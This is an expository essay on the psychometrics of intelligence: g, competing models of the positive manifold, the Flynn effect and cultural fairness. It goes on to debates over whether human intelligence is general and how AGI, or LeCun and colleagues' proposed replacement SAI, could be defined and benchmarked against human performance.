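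The estimated correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance has fallen a long way. For many years psychologists quoted 0.51, from a summary published in 1998. Most of the difference between the older and newer estimates comes from a correction for range restriction. Among professional basketball players, height may hardly predict success, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if a company hires only people with high test scores, the correlation among its employees will be lower than among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards.

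*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the adjustment was usually too large. Its size was based on studies of applicants, but about 80% of the studies it was applied to had tested people already in the job, whose employers had mostly chosen them on other grounds. Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimated correlation to 0.31, and the studies published since 2000, with 40,740 workers, give 0.22. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score would do the job better about 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.22, compared with 67% at 0.51.

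This dispute continues. Ones and Viswesvaran defend the larger correction for existing employees in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, and both contributed to *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, found that using national norms instead of the actual applicant pool also causes overcorrection. The tests certainly predict job performance to some extent, but probably less well than psychologists believed in 2007, when Legg and Hutter wrote that the tests have "significant predictive power" for mentally demanding pursuits.

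### Factor analysis with three tests

Spearman explained the positive manifold with a single quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such a quantity. It is used to find a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's loading.

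Suppose that number series, vocabulary and mental rotation have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor, and that the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

| | Vocabulary | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|
| **Number series** | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| **Vocabulary** | | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

A researcher starts with the correlations and works backwards. For number series, the calculation is

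$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the loading of the first test and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second tests. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. In this example the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. In large sets of real tests, *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

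Finding *g* is less of a discovery than it sounds. Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can always extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. This is a theorem of algebra, so it holds whatever the variables measure. The calculation above was also bound to fit because it used three correlations to find three loadings. With four tests there are six correlations and only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit. It doesn't fit real tests, because some groups of tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would imply.

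### Three ways to get the same table without *g*

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could appear even if people had no general ability. In his model, the mind contains many small, unrelated processes, and every test uses some of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 such processes, and being good at one has no connection with being good at any other. Number series uses 6,400 of them, vocabulary 4,900 and mental rotation 3,600, all picked at random. Number series and vocabulary can then be expected to share 64% of 4,900, or 3,136. If all the processes contribute equally to the scores, the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

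$$r_{12} = \frac{3{,}136}{\sqrt{6{,}400 \times 4{,}900}} = 0.56$$

The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other two pairs, exactly as in Spearman's model. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two models and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they give "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman and replies that Thomson offered his model only as an illustration, never as a description of the mind. Tredoux also thinks the model amounts to Spearman's idea approached from a different starting point. This is partly right, because one could add up how good a person is at all 10,000 processes and call the total general intelligence. But that total would be a summary of the processes and would not cause anything.

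A second alternative, mutualism, comes from ecology. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, imagine biologists who measure the water quality, plants and fish in several small lakes and find that lakes which are good in one respect tend to be good in the others. The biologists would not have to conclude that each lake has a hidden quantity of general goodness. The plants may improve the water, and better water may support more fish. Similarly, a good short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. In the model, each ability grows according to

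$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach without help, and $M_{ij}$ is how much it benefits from ability $j$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew the limit of each ability independently of the others. When the abilities did not help each other, the correlations between them were close to zero. When they did, with every $M_{ij}$ set to 0.05, the correlations rose to around 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results well.

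Mutualism can reproduce the small table too. Suppose the strength with which two abilities help each other is 0.26 for number series and vocabulary, 0.19 for number series and mental rotation, and 0.14 for vocabulary and mental rotation. If the three limits are independent and equally variable, the final correlations are again 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, to two decimal places.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a more specific relative of Thomson's model. It separates processes that serve only one kind of material, such as words or shapes, from executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind. Many different tests need executive processes, but no single process is necessary for all of them. A simplified version with three executive processes might have these loadings:

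| | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Mental rotation | 0 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Number series and vocabulary share only the first process, so their correlation is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. The correlations for the other two pairs are again 0.48 and 0.42, although no process contributes to all three tests.

According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but executive processes cannot compensate for one another. The full theory therefore doesn't simply add up the contributions of each process. Someone who keeps losing track of the goal will do badly on many kinds of test, however good their vocabulary is.

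### What evidence could separate the theories?

All these models can produce the same correlations, so collecting more test scores won't show which is right. Evidence from brain damage looks more promising. An injury in one place can impair spatial ability but not verbal ability, while an injury elsewhere does the opposite. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if people used the same general ability for both. But defenders of *g* can reply that the injuries impair more specific abilities and not *g* itself. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, used the same kind of evidence against Thomson, arguing that if a test relies on thousands of scattered processes, damage anywhere should lower the score a little. Process overlap theory explains the evidence better than either of the older theories because it includes specific processes that an injury could impair.

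If *g* has a single cause, researchers might also hope to find it in the brain. They have proposed mental speed, brain size and several other causes. One of the better candidates is the condition of the white matter, the fibres that connect different regions, but it accounts for only about 10% of the differences in *g*. The failure to find one dominant cause counts against Spearman's explanation, but not strongly, because a real cause may be hard to measure.

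The best way to test mutualism is to follow people over time. If abilities help each other, people with larger vocabularies should later improve more in reasoning, and good reasoners should improve more in vocabulary. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported both effects in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*. They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Mutualism fitted the changes better than either a *g* model or investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge but gain no reasoning ability in return. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

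Later evidence is less clear. Ren and colleagues reported in 2026 that the abilities to learn associations and to solve new problems reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. A comment, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, used simulated data to argue that their analysis did not establish this. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* adds that many such studies have tested people only twice or used small or selective samples. None of these studies were experiments, so something else, such as a good school, might have improved both abilities.

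Mutualism also explains why infant test scores predict adult scores so poorly. In the model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated only as they develop. However, infant tests may measure different things from adult ones. The longitudinal studies make it likely that some abilities help others grow, but they don't show that this accounts for the whole positive manifold. Abilities could help each other and also depend on shared causes such as health.

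### A factor that exists only in groups

Kovacs and Conway argue that *g* is a summary of how people differ, whichever theory is right. If a meteor killed everyone on Earth except one person, the survivor could still reason, remember and fail to solve problems, but would not have *g*, because there would be no other people to compare them with.

They illustrate the mistake with someone called John. If John's vocabulary is better than most people's, he is probably also better than most at mental rotation. It does not follow that he used his general intelligence on both tests. Test scores from a group support claims about how John compares with other people, but not about which mental processes he used. Jensen agreed that *g* was not a mental process, and thought it reflected some property that all mental processes share, such as speed.

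Typing is a simpler case in which the correlation across people reverses within one person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who tries to go faster will make more mistakes.

Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, looked for such differences in four studies of Greek children. In one, they tested children three times, a year apart. The correlations among the tests hardly changed, but the children who improved across the tests in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, children aged five to seven had 30 sessions of attention training, and the processes they practised were much less closely linked within each child than across children. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that *g* is "very weakly related" to how an individual child develops. In the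 two broadest studies, they observed children only twice and used a model to fill in further stages, so the two studies with more observations are better evidence.

IQ tests let a psychologist judge many abilities from a few tasks because human abilities tend to go together, but a machine's may not. A program that completes number series may have no vocabulary at all, and Spearman's data give no reason to expect otherwise. A single machine has no *g*, for the same reason that the survivor has none, and a factor analysis of many AI systems would describe only that group. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, by contrast, would apply even to the only agent in existence, so *g* is not a rough human version of it.

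### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Since one factor doesn't fit real test scores, most psychologists now arrange abilities in a hierarchy. The most widely used arrangement is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, 17 broad ones above them and *g* at the top. Six of the broad abilities are still tentative, including emotional intelligence and abilities involving touch and smell. Nearly all the parts of the major test batteries measure *g* and one of six others:

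| Broad ability | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems |
| Comprehension-knowledge | using what one has learned, including vocabulary |
| Working memory capacity | holding information in mind and working with it |
| Learning efficiency | storing new information and recalling it later |
| Processing speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly |
| Visual processing | imagining and manipulating shapes |

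One good reason to separate these abilities is that fluid reasoning begins to decline after early adulthood, while comprehension-knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood. The categories are also useful for prediction. *Cognitive-Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 122 test batteries and found that fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge were among the most consistent cognitive predictors of mathematical skill.

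The CHC model classifies abilities by how closely people's test scores correlate. It doesn't explain how anyone reasons or remembers. It also can't settle whether *g* exists, because a model in which the broad abilities correlate with each other, with no general factor above them, usually fits the scores at least as well. The list of abilities depends on what psychologists have chosen to test in people, so a definition of AGI based on that list depends on those choices too.

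### Rising scores

Performance on IQ tests rose by about 3 points per decade during the twentieth century. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The rise doesn't show up in average scores because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. At that rate, a person with an average score in 1950 would have scored about 85 by the standards of 2000.

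The rise in IQ scores can affect whether a convicted murderer is executed, because some American courts use an IQ of around 70 as a threshold for eligibility. A prisoner who scores 73 on a test with 20-year-old norms might score 67 on a new one.

Genetic change is far too slow to explain the Flynn effect, so most of it must come from changes in people's surroundings. The effect is compatible with stable individual scores, because a whole generation can score higher while its members keep the same ranking. Researchers disagree about whether the rise has continued, slowed or reversed in recent years.

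They also disagree about whether people have become more intelligent or only better at certain tests. If *g* had risen by 15 points and nothing else had changed, scores on the three tests in the earlier example would have risen in proportion to their loadings, by 12, 10.5 and 9 points. Kovacs and Conway instead report gains as high as 15 points per generation on Raven's progressive matrices, the test of abstract patterns, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

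*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using records from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of the same children's test between 1957 and 1999. Scores on puzzles and other non-verbal tasks rose more than their *g* loadings would predict, and verbal scores rose less. But when the study compared children born at different times, instead of different versions of the test, verbal IQ had risen slightly more than non-verbal IQ. Earlier studies also contradict each other. A rise in *g* is therefore unlikely to fully explain the Flynn effect, but it may be part of the explanation.

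### Comparing people from different cultures

Testers have struggled with culture from the beginning. Lewis Terman had to revise Binet's test for American children because the French age norms did not fit them. David Wechsler added non-verbal problems so that deaf people and those taking the test in a second language would not be at a disadvantage. John Raven went further and used only abstract shapes.

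A fair comparison between groups requires that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question about coins fails this requirement if one group rarely uses them. The Flynn effect gives reason to doubt that questions about abstract shapes avoid this problem. Raven intended his matrices to depend less on culture, yet scores on them show some of the largest gains, within countries whose schools, jobs and entertainment were changing. If two generations of one country can differ by 15 points for reasons nobody fully understands, a 15-point gap between two countries is very weak evidence about their people's underlying abilities.

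Culture also affects which abilities people value. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this may make a truly objective comparison between cultures impossible, and that they faced the same problem in deciding how much weight to give each environment. Much of the other evidence comes from a limited range of places. Breit and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared the stability of scores between countries or cultures. Demetriou and colleagues say that others need to repeat their work in different languages and school systems. The positive manifold has appeared in a variety of populations, so it is a safer generalisation than any ranking of those populations.

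### Boring's definition and Borsboom's objection

In 1923 Boring defined intelligence as what the tests measure, choosing a working measure over a theory. The measure proved stable and predicted many other things, so it was fruitful in Carnap's sense. Legg and Hutter instead began with an exact definition that nobody could use as a test.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists usually assess this by checking whether scores relate to other things as they should, for example whether an intelligence test agrees with similar tests and predicts success at school. In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected that this is not enough, because a test is a valid measure of a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury rise. An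 intelligence test is a valid measure of general ability only if people have such an ability and it affects their answers. Under both Thomson's model and mutualism, no such ability affects the answers.

Borsboom later helped to rehabilitate Boring's definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014), he and two colleagues argued that if mutualism is correct, *g* is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the genes or the brain is useless. A consumer price index likewise summarises the prices of bread, rent and petrol without making any of them go up. *What Is IQ?* draws the same conclusion from process overlap theory and treats an IQ score as an index of several abilities.

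An index depends on which tests it includes and how they are weighted, just as the universal intelligence score depends on the reference machine. This matters much less for people because of the positive manifold. In the earlier example, a total that weights the three tests equally and one that gives number series three times the weight correlate at 0.97, so most people would keep nearly the same rank. No such pattern is guaranteed among all possible agents, so changing the weights could put the specialist ahead of the generalist.

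### Do the experts agree?

Legg and Hutter wrote that psychologists had reached "a fair degree of consensus" on the scientific definition of intelligence and how to measure it. They cited a statement signed by 52 experts and a comparison of the definitions that experts gave in 1921 and 1986.

These sources don't show much agreement on a definition. Linda Gottfredson, who wrote the statement, invited 131 researchers to sign it, and 48 of the 100 who replied declined, though not always because they disagreed. The 1986 definitions come from a book edited by Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman, in which about two dozen experts gave about as many different answers. Legg and Hutter themselves quote Sternberg's remark that there seemed to be almost as many definitions as experts. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association, led by Ulric Neisser, concluded that no existing concept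 of intelligence had answered all the important questions or won universal support.

Experts agree more when they choose from a list. In the 1980s Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman surveyed 661 of them, and more than 95% selected abstract reasoning, problem-solving and the capacity to acquire knowledge as important elements of intelligence. About three quarters selected adaptation to one's environment, which fits Legg and Hutter's definition fairly well. Only about a quarter selected goal-directedness. This suggests that success is more central in Legg and Hutter's ten definitions than most experts would have made it. It doesn't refute a definition based on achieving goals, since some of the experts may have taken "goal-directedness" to mean determination.

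The consensus on measurement is stronger, although researchers agree more on the statistics than on what they mean. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations in the Positive Manifold?*, most researchers accept that *g* can describe the positive manifold, but what *g* is remains the subject of "a lively debate".

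## Is human intelligence general?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. This pattern doesn't show how wide a range of problems people can handle, because psychologists use only the kinds of test that people can do. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether that range is wide enough to count as general.

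Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough continuations. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes an earlier talk in which he remarked that the problems we can imagine are simply the ones we are able to imagine. On this view, we feel general because we cannot picture problems beyond our limits.

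Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he thought generality depended on what a system's architecture could learn "given enough time and memory (and data)", and he called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

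LeCun and Hassabis were using "general" in different senses. The word can refer to how much someone can already do, how much they could learn, or what their brain could compute in principle. A woman who has never seen a chessboard can't play chess, but she could learn the rules in an afternoon and become a decent player in a few years. With unlimited paper and millions of years, she could in principle beat the world champion by working through a chess program by hand. LeCun was talking about what people achieve under real limits, and Hassabis about what they could do without those limits.

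### Are people specialised?

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They accuse their opponents of circular reasoning, because people define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the best example of it. They argue that evolution instead fitted us for survival in the physical world. This would explain Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess. Other animals also have abilities that we lack, such as echolocation.

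They return to chess with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. He represents the limit of human adaptation to the game, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

The charge of circularity is fair when someone defines general intelligence as the scope of human action, as Newell and Simon did. On that definition, "humans are general" is true but uninformative. Comparing humans with something else need not be circular. A person can learn to cook, sail, speak Finnish and do algebra, while a chess program can learn none of these. These examples come from human life, but most lists of varied tasks would give the same result.

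The chess argument is weaker because Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well humans play chess, not on the range of problems they can solve. It also fits poorly with LeCun's later view, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, that intelligence shows when you solve new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. By that standard, Carlsen's results after decades of practice are poor evidence about human intelligence, and watching people try a game they have never seen would be more informative.

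Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that people's present skills are narrow than that their capacity to learn is narrow. Most adults cannot fly a plane, read Tamil or set a broken bone. But nearly anyone could have learned at least one of these, and this capacity to learn is what seems general about people.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Part of their argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. A learner has to sort a finite set of objects into $c$ classes. It sees the correct class for some of the objects and guesses the rest. If every possible way of assigning objects to classes is equally likely, the expected share of wrong guesses is

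$$\frac{c-1}{c}$$

for every learner. With two classes, any method gets half its guesses wrong on average, including a method that ignores the examples.

This is because the examples contain no information about the other objects. Among all the assignments that fit the examples, equal numbers put the next object in each class. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

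A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a learner sees the first two symbols of a three-symbol sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. In some programming language, 000 and 111 might each take 2 bits to describe, 010 and 101 might each take 3, and the other four possible sequences might each take 4. If each extra bit halves a sequence's weight, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and all eight add up to 1.

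| Learner's rule | Sequences it gets right | Score with equal weights | Score with simplicity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last symbol | 000, 011, 100, 111 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Switch to the other symbol | 001, 010, 101, 110 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Continue the simplest pattern | 000, 010, 101, 111 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

All three learners tie under equal weights, as the theorem requires, but not under simplicity weights, so the theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score. The simplicity weights, however, depend on the language used for the descriptions. If 001 and 110 had the 2-bit descriptions and 000 and 111 had 4-bit ones, the learner that always switches would score 0.75 and come first.

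Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for a finite version of the intelligence score. In his version, all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, and no environment returns to a state it has left. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1, an agent that plans well and an agent that does nothing both score 0.5. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future.

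Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument that doesn't depend on averages. They say that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. This is true, but so is the same claim about any physical machine. Suppose objects differ in 50 yes-or-no features. There are then about $10^{15}$ kinds of object, and a rule for sorting them into two classes must assign each kind to a class. Most such rules have no pattern, so storing one would take about 140 terabytes. With 300 features, it would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. People cannot learn these rules, but nobody has any reason to want to, since the assignments are effectively random. A standard that every possible machine fails so badly doesn't show that people are especially narrow.

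### What finite resources change

A preference for simplicity leaves some difficulties, especially for an agent that has to search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) considered the problem of finding the highest value of an unknown function, such as finding the mixture of chemicals that cures the most patients. They proved that some search methods do better than others when simple functions have more weight, but only by a limited amount.

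Everitt and colleagues call the obstacle a needle in a haystack, a function that is 0 everywhere except at one point. Like Legg's environment with many buttons, it has a short description, but an agent can solve it only by trial and error. Because of such functions, the expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of points, even for a searcher with unlimited computing power. They add that the proportion may be tiny, so the result is not a reason for pessimism about practical search.

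Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that the agent divides its energy evenly and that learning one task doesn't help with another. An agent could instead spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on. Arithmetic learned for one task would also help with thousands of others.

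How much real tasks overlap is an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found a surprising amount of overlap. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and trained a network designed for photographs to classify the rows. The network did well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained networks with random settings also favoured simple sequences.

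Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learning method can serve many fields because real data are mostly simple in similar ways. They also identify a limit that does come from finite resources. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out some short procedures that take many steps to run.

Their evidence supports a general method of learning, not a single trained system that is best at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them, although they acknowledge that it sometimes helps. For any one task and a fixed budget, the best possible specialist does at least as well as any generalist, because it could copy what the generalist does, but the generalist need not be much worse. The distinction between a learning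 method and a trained system also applies to people. The same kind of brain can learn medicine or plumbing, but few people have time to master both.

### Games without familiar cues

If human learning is specialised, people should learn less well when a task no longer looks like anything in ordinary life. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They did not tell players the goal. They disguised the game in various ways without changing its underlying structure, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

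| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
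| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

So many players gave up on the last version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to finish. The 20-minute figure therefore probably understates how hard it was. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorising it.

The researchers also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the original, and 6,500 when meaningless textures replaced the familiar pictures. The program, which started with no information about ladders or monsters, needed about 4 million actions for each version. Most other changes to the game's appearance didn't affect the program's performance either. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network is designed for images in which they do.

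These results support part of LeCun's view. People learn the game quickly largely because they already know a lot about the world it resembles. But the disguise only halved their advantage in the smaller game, where the program still needed about 600 times as many actions as they did. People also kept some useful knowledge, including how gravity works, what the arrow keys do and that games usually have a goal. Nobody compared people with the program on the fully disguised version of the larger game, because that game was too difficult for the program.

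Knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Some of this knowledge appears very early. Babies as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but do not recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues observe that the earliest expectations to develop were also the most important in their game. This fits the idea that evolution prepared people for a world of solid objects. However, babies may have learned even the earliest of these expectations in their first two months, and the order of importance comes from a single game.

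People's ability to learn is therefore general to a considerable degree, but not equally in every area. They can learn things that neither evolution nor experience has prepared them for, but much more slowly. This may also help explain why people did no better than a simple table-learning program in the abstract environments of Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

### Writing, tools and culture

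An experiment with one person at a screen leaves out much of what makes people capable. Someone who cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally can do it on paper, which supplies some of the memory that LeCun says we lack. People cannot navigate by echoes as well as bats, but they have built sonar. Writing and teaching allow a student to learn calculus in a year without having to invent it.

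The strongest part of Hassabis's reply is that people designed the 747 even though evolution did not prepare them to do so. But no individual could have designed it alone, so the aeroplane is better evidence about societies than about brains. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that people with computers, or in organisations, are closer to general intelligence than individuals are. It adds that organisations also have blind spots, partly because of their members' incentives.

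Tools can also let people do more without understanding more. Anyone with a chess program on their phone could beat Magnus Carlsen and learn nothing about chess. And the historical record is a biased sample of problems, because people are far more likely to have written about the ones they solved than the ones they never noticed.

### Could a brain learn anything computable?

Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines is almost true by definition. Turing based his machine on a clerk with paper and pencil, so a person with unlimited paper, time and patience could carry out any program. So could a cheap laptop with unlimited memory. People are as general as any computer can be in this sense, but that shows little about their intelligence, because someone still has to find the right program.

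Hassabis went further and said that such a system can learn anything computable. If learning means working out a pattern from data, that is false for every computable learner. Suppose a program predicts the next bit of any sequence. A second program can run the first and always output the opposite of the bit it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong every time, however much time and memory it has. If the brain works like a Turing machine, it must also fail on some sequence in the same way. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

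Hassabis's claim is more plausible if learning includes being taught. A teacher who knew the rule behind the sequence could explain it step by step, and a student with enough paper could follow it. Such sequences are also unlikely to matter in practice, since producing one requires a complete model of the learner. But they show that even unlimited resources would not make people general in every sense.

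### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They set three tests for a replacement. It must be feasible, it must be internally consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general, and researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They then argue that the best-known definitions fail:

| Definition | Test that it supposedly fails |
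|---|---|
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (the proposal with thirty-three authors) | Consistency |
| Nearly any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Consistency |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | Consistency |
| A wide range of tasks at or above human level (Google DeepMind's scheme) | Feasibility |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Feasibility |
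| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Consistency and measurement |

The last definition appears twice in their table. They credit it once to the Google DeepMind researchers and reject it as inconsistent, and once to OpenAI and reject it as impossible to assess. The repetition suggests that they did not sort the definitions very carefully, although a definition can fail two tests.

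They also misjudge Legg and Hutter, objecting that no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter defined a scale, not a pass mark. Even an agent that acts at random has a place on it, and the scale doesn't require that any system be able to reach the top.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An AI system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect such systems to consist of cooperating specialists, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not also do the laundry.

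The shift from present skill to learning is sensible, since nobody can test a system on every task in advance. Taken literally, however, SAI fails one of the paper's own tests, feasibility, because a person can already play noughts and crosses perfectly and nothing can do better. Elsewhere the paper limits the goal to "anything important" that people can do, which avoids this problem but requires someone to decide what is important. The paper acknowledges that it does not define "utility" and treats the choice of definition as largely separate from its argument.

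It is hard to see how SAI could be separate from human interests. Suppose one system takes a day to learn to diagnose a new disease and ten days to learn to write a good song, while another takes ten days for the disease and one for the song. Nobody can say which adapts faster overall without deciding how much each task matters. If people make that decision, SAI depends on human interests, just as Legg and Hutter's score would if its weights favoured tasks that people care about. SAI is consistent only in that it avoids the word "general".

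Speed is also ambiguous, because it can be measured by time or by amount of practice. A program might learn a skill in an hour with a million attempts, while a person takes a week but needs only a hundred. A measure of speed alone would also reward built-in knowledge, which Chollet's formula was designed to discount, because a system that already has a skill needs no time to acquire it. Finally, Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance as the standard for measuring progress, yet they define SAI as exceeding humans at whatever humans can do. Checking whether a system had reached SAI would require a human score for every task and a decision about which humans to test.

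## Can human performance serve as the benchmark for AI?

Calling a machine human-level requires a human baseline, which is the score of a chosen group of people on the same tasks. Whoever builds the baseline has to decide which people to test, what tools to allow them, and whether to use their best score or a typical one.

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that company definitions of AGI usually leave open which humans AI is compared with. OpenAI's and Google's definitions both refer to "humans", but neither specifies whether that means the best person at each task, a random person or an average.

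### Which people, and with what help?

Most adults cannot read a word of Finnish, so a program that knows ten words is better at it than the median adult but far worse than a professional translator. The choice of comparison group matters much less for something nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a friend's face.

Matching the human median on every task is also a high standard. If skill at each of ten tasks were independent of skill at the others, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be much larger, but a machine that met this standard would still be more consistently competent than most people.

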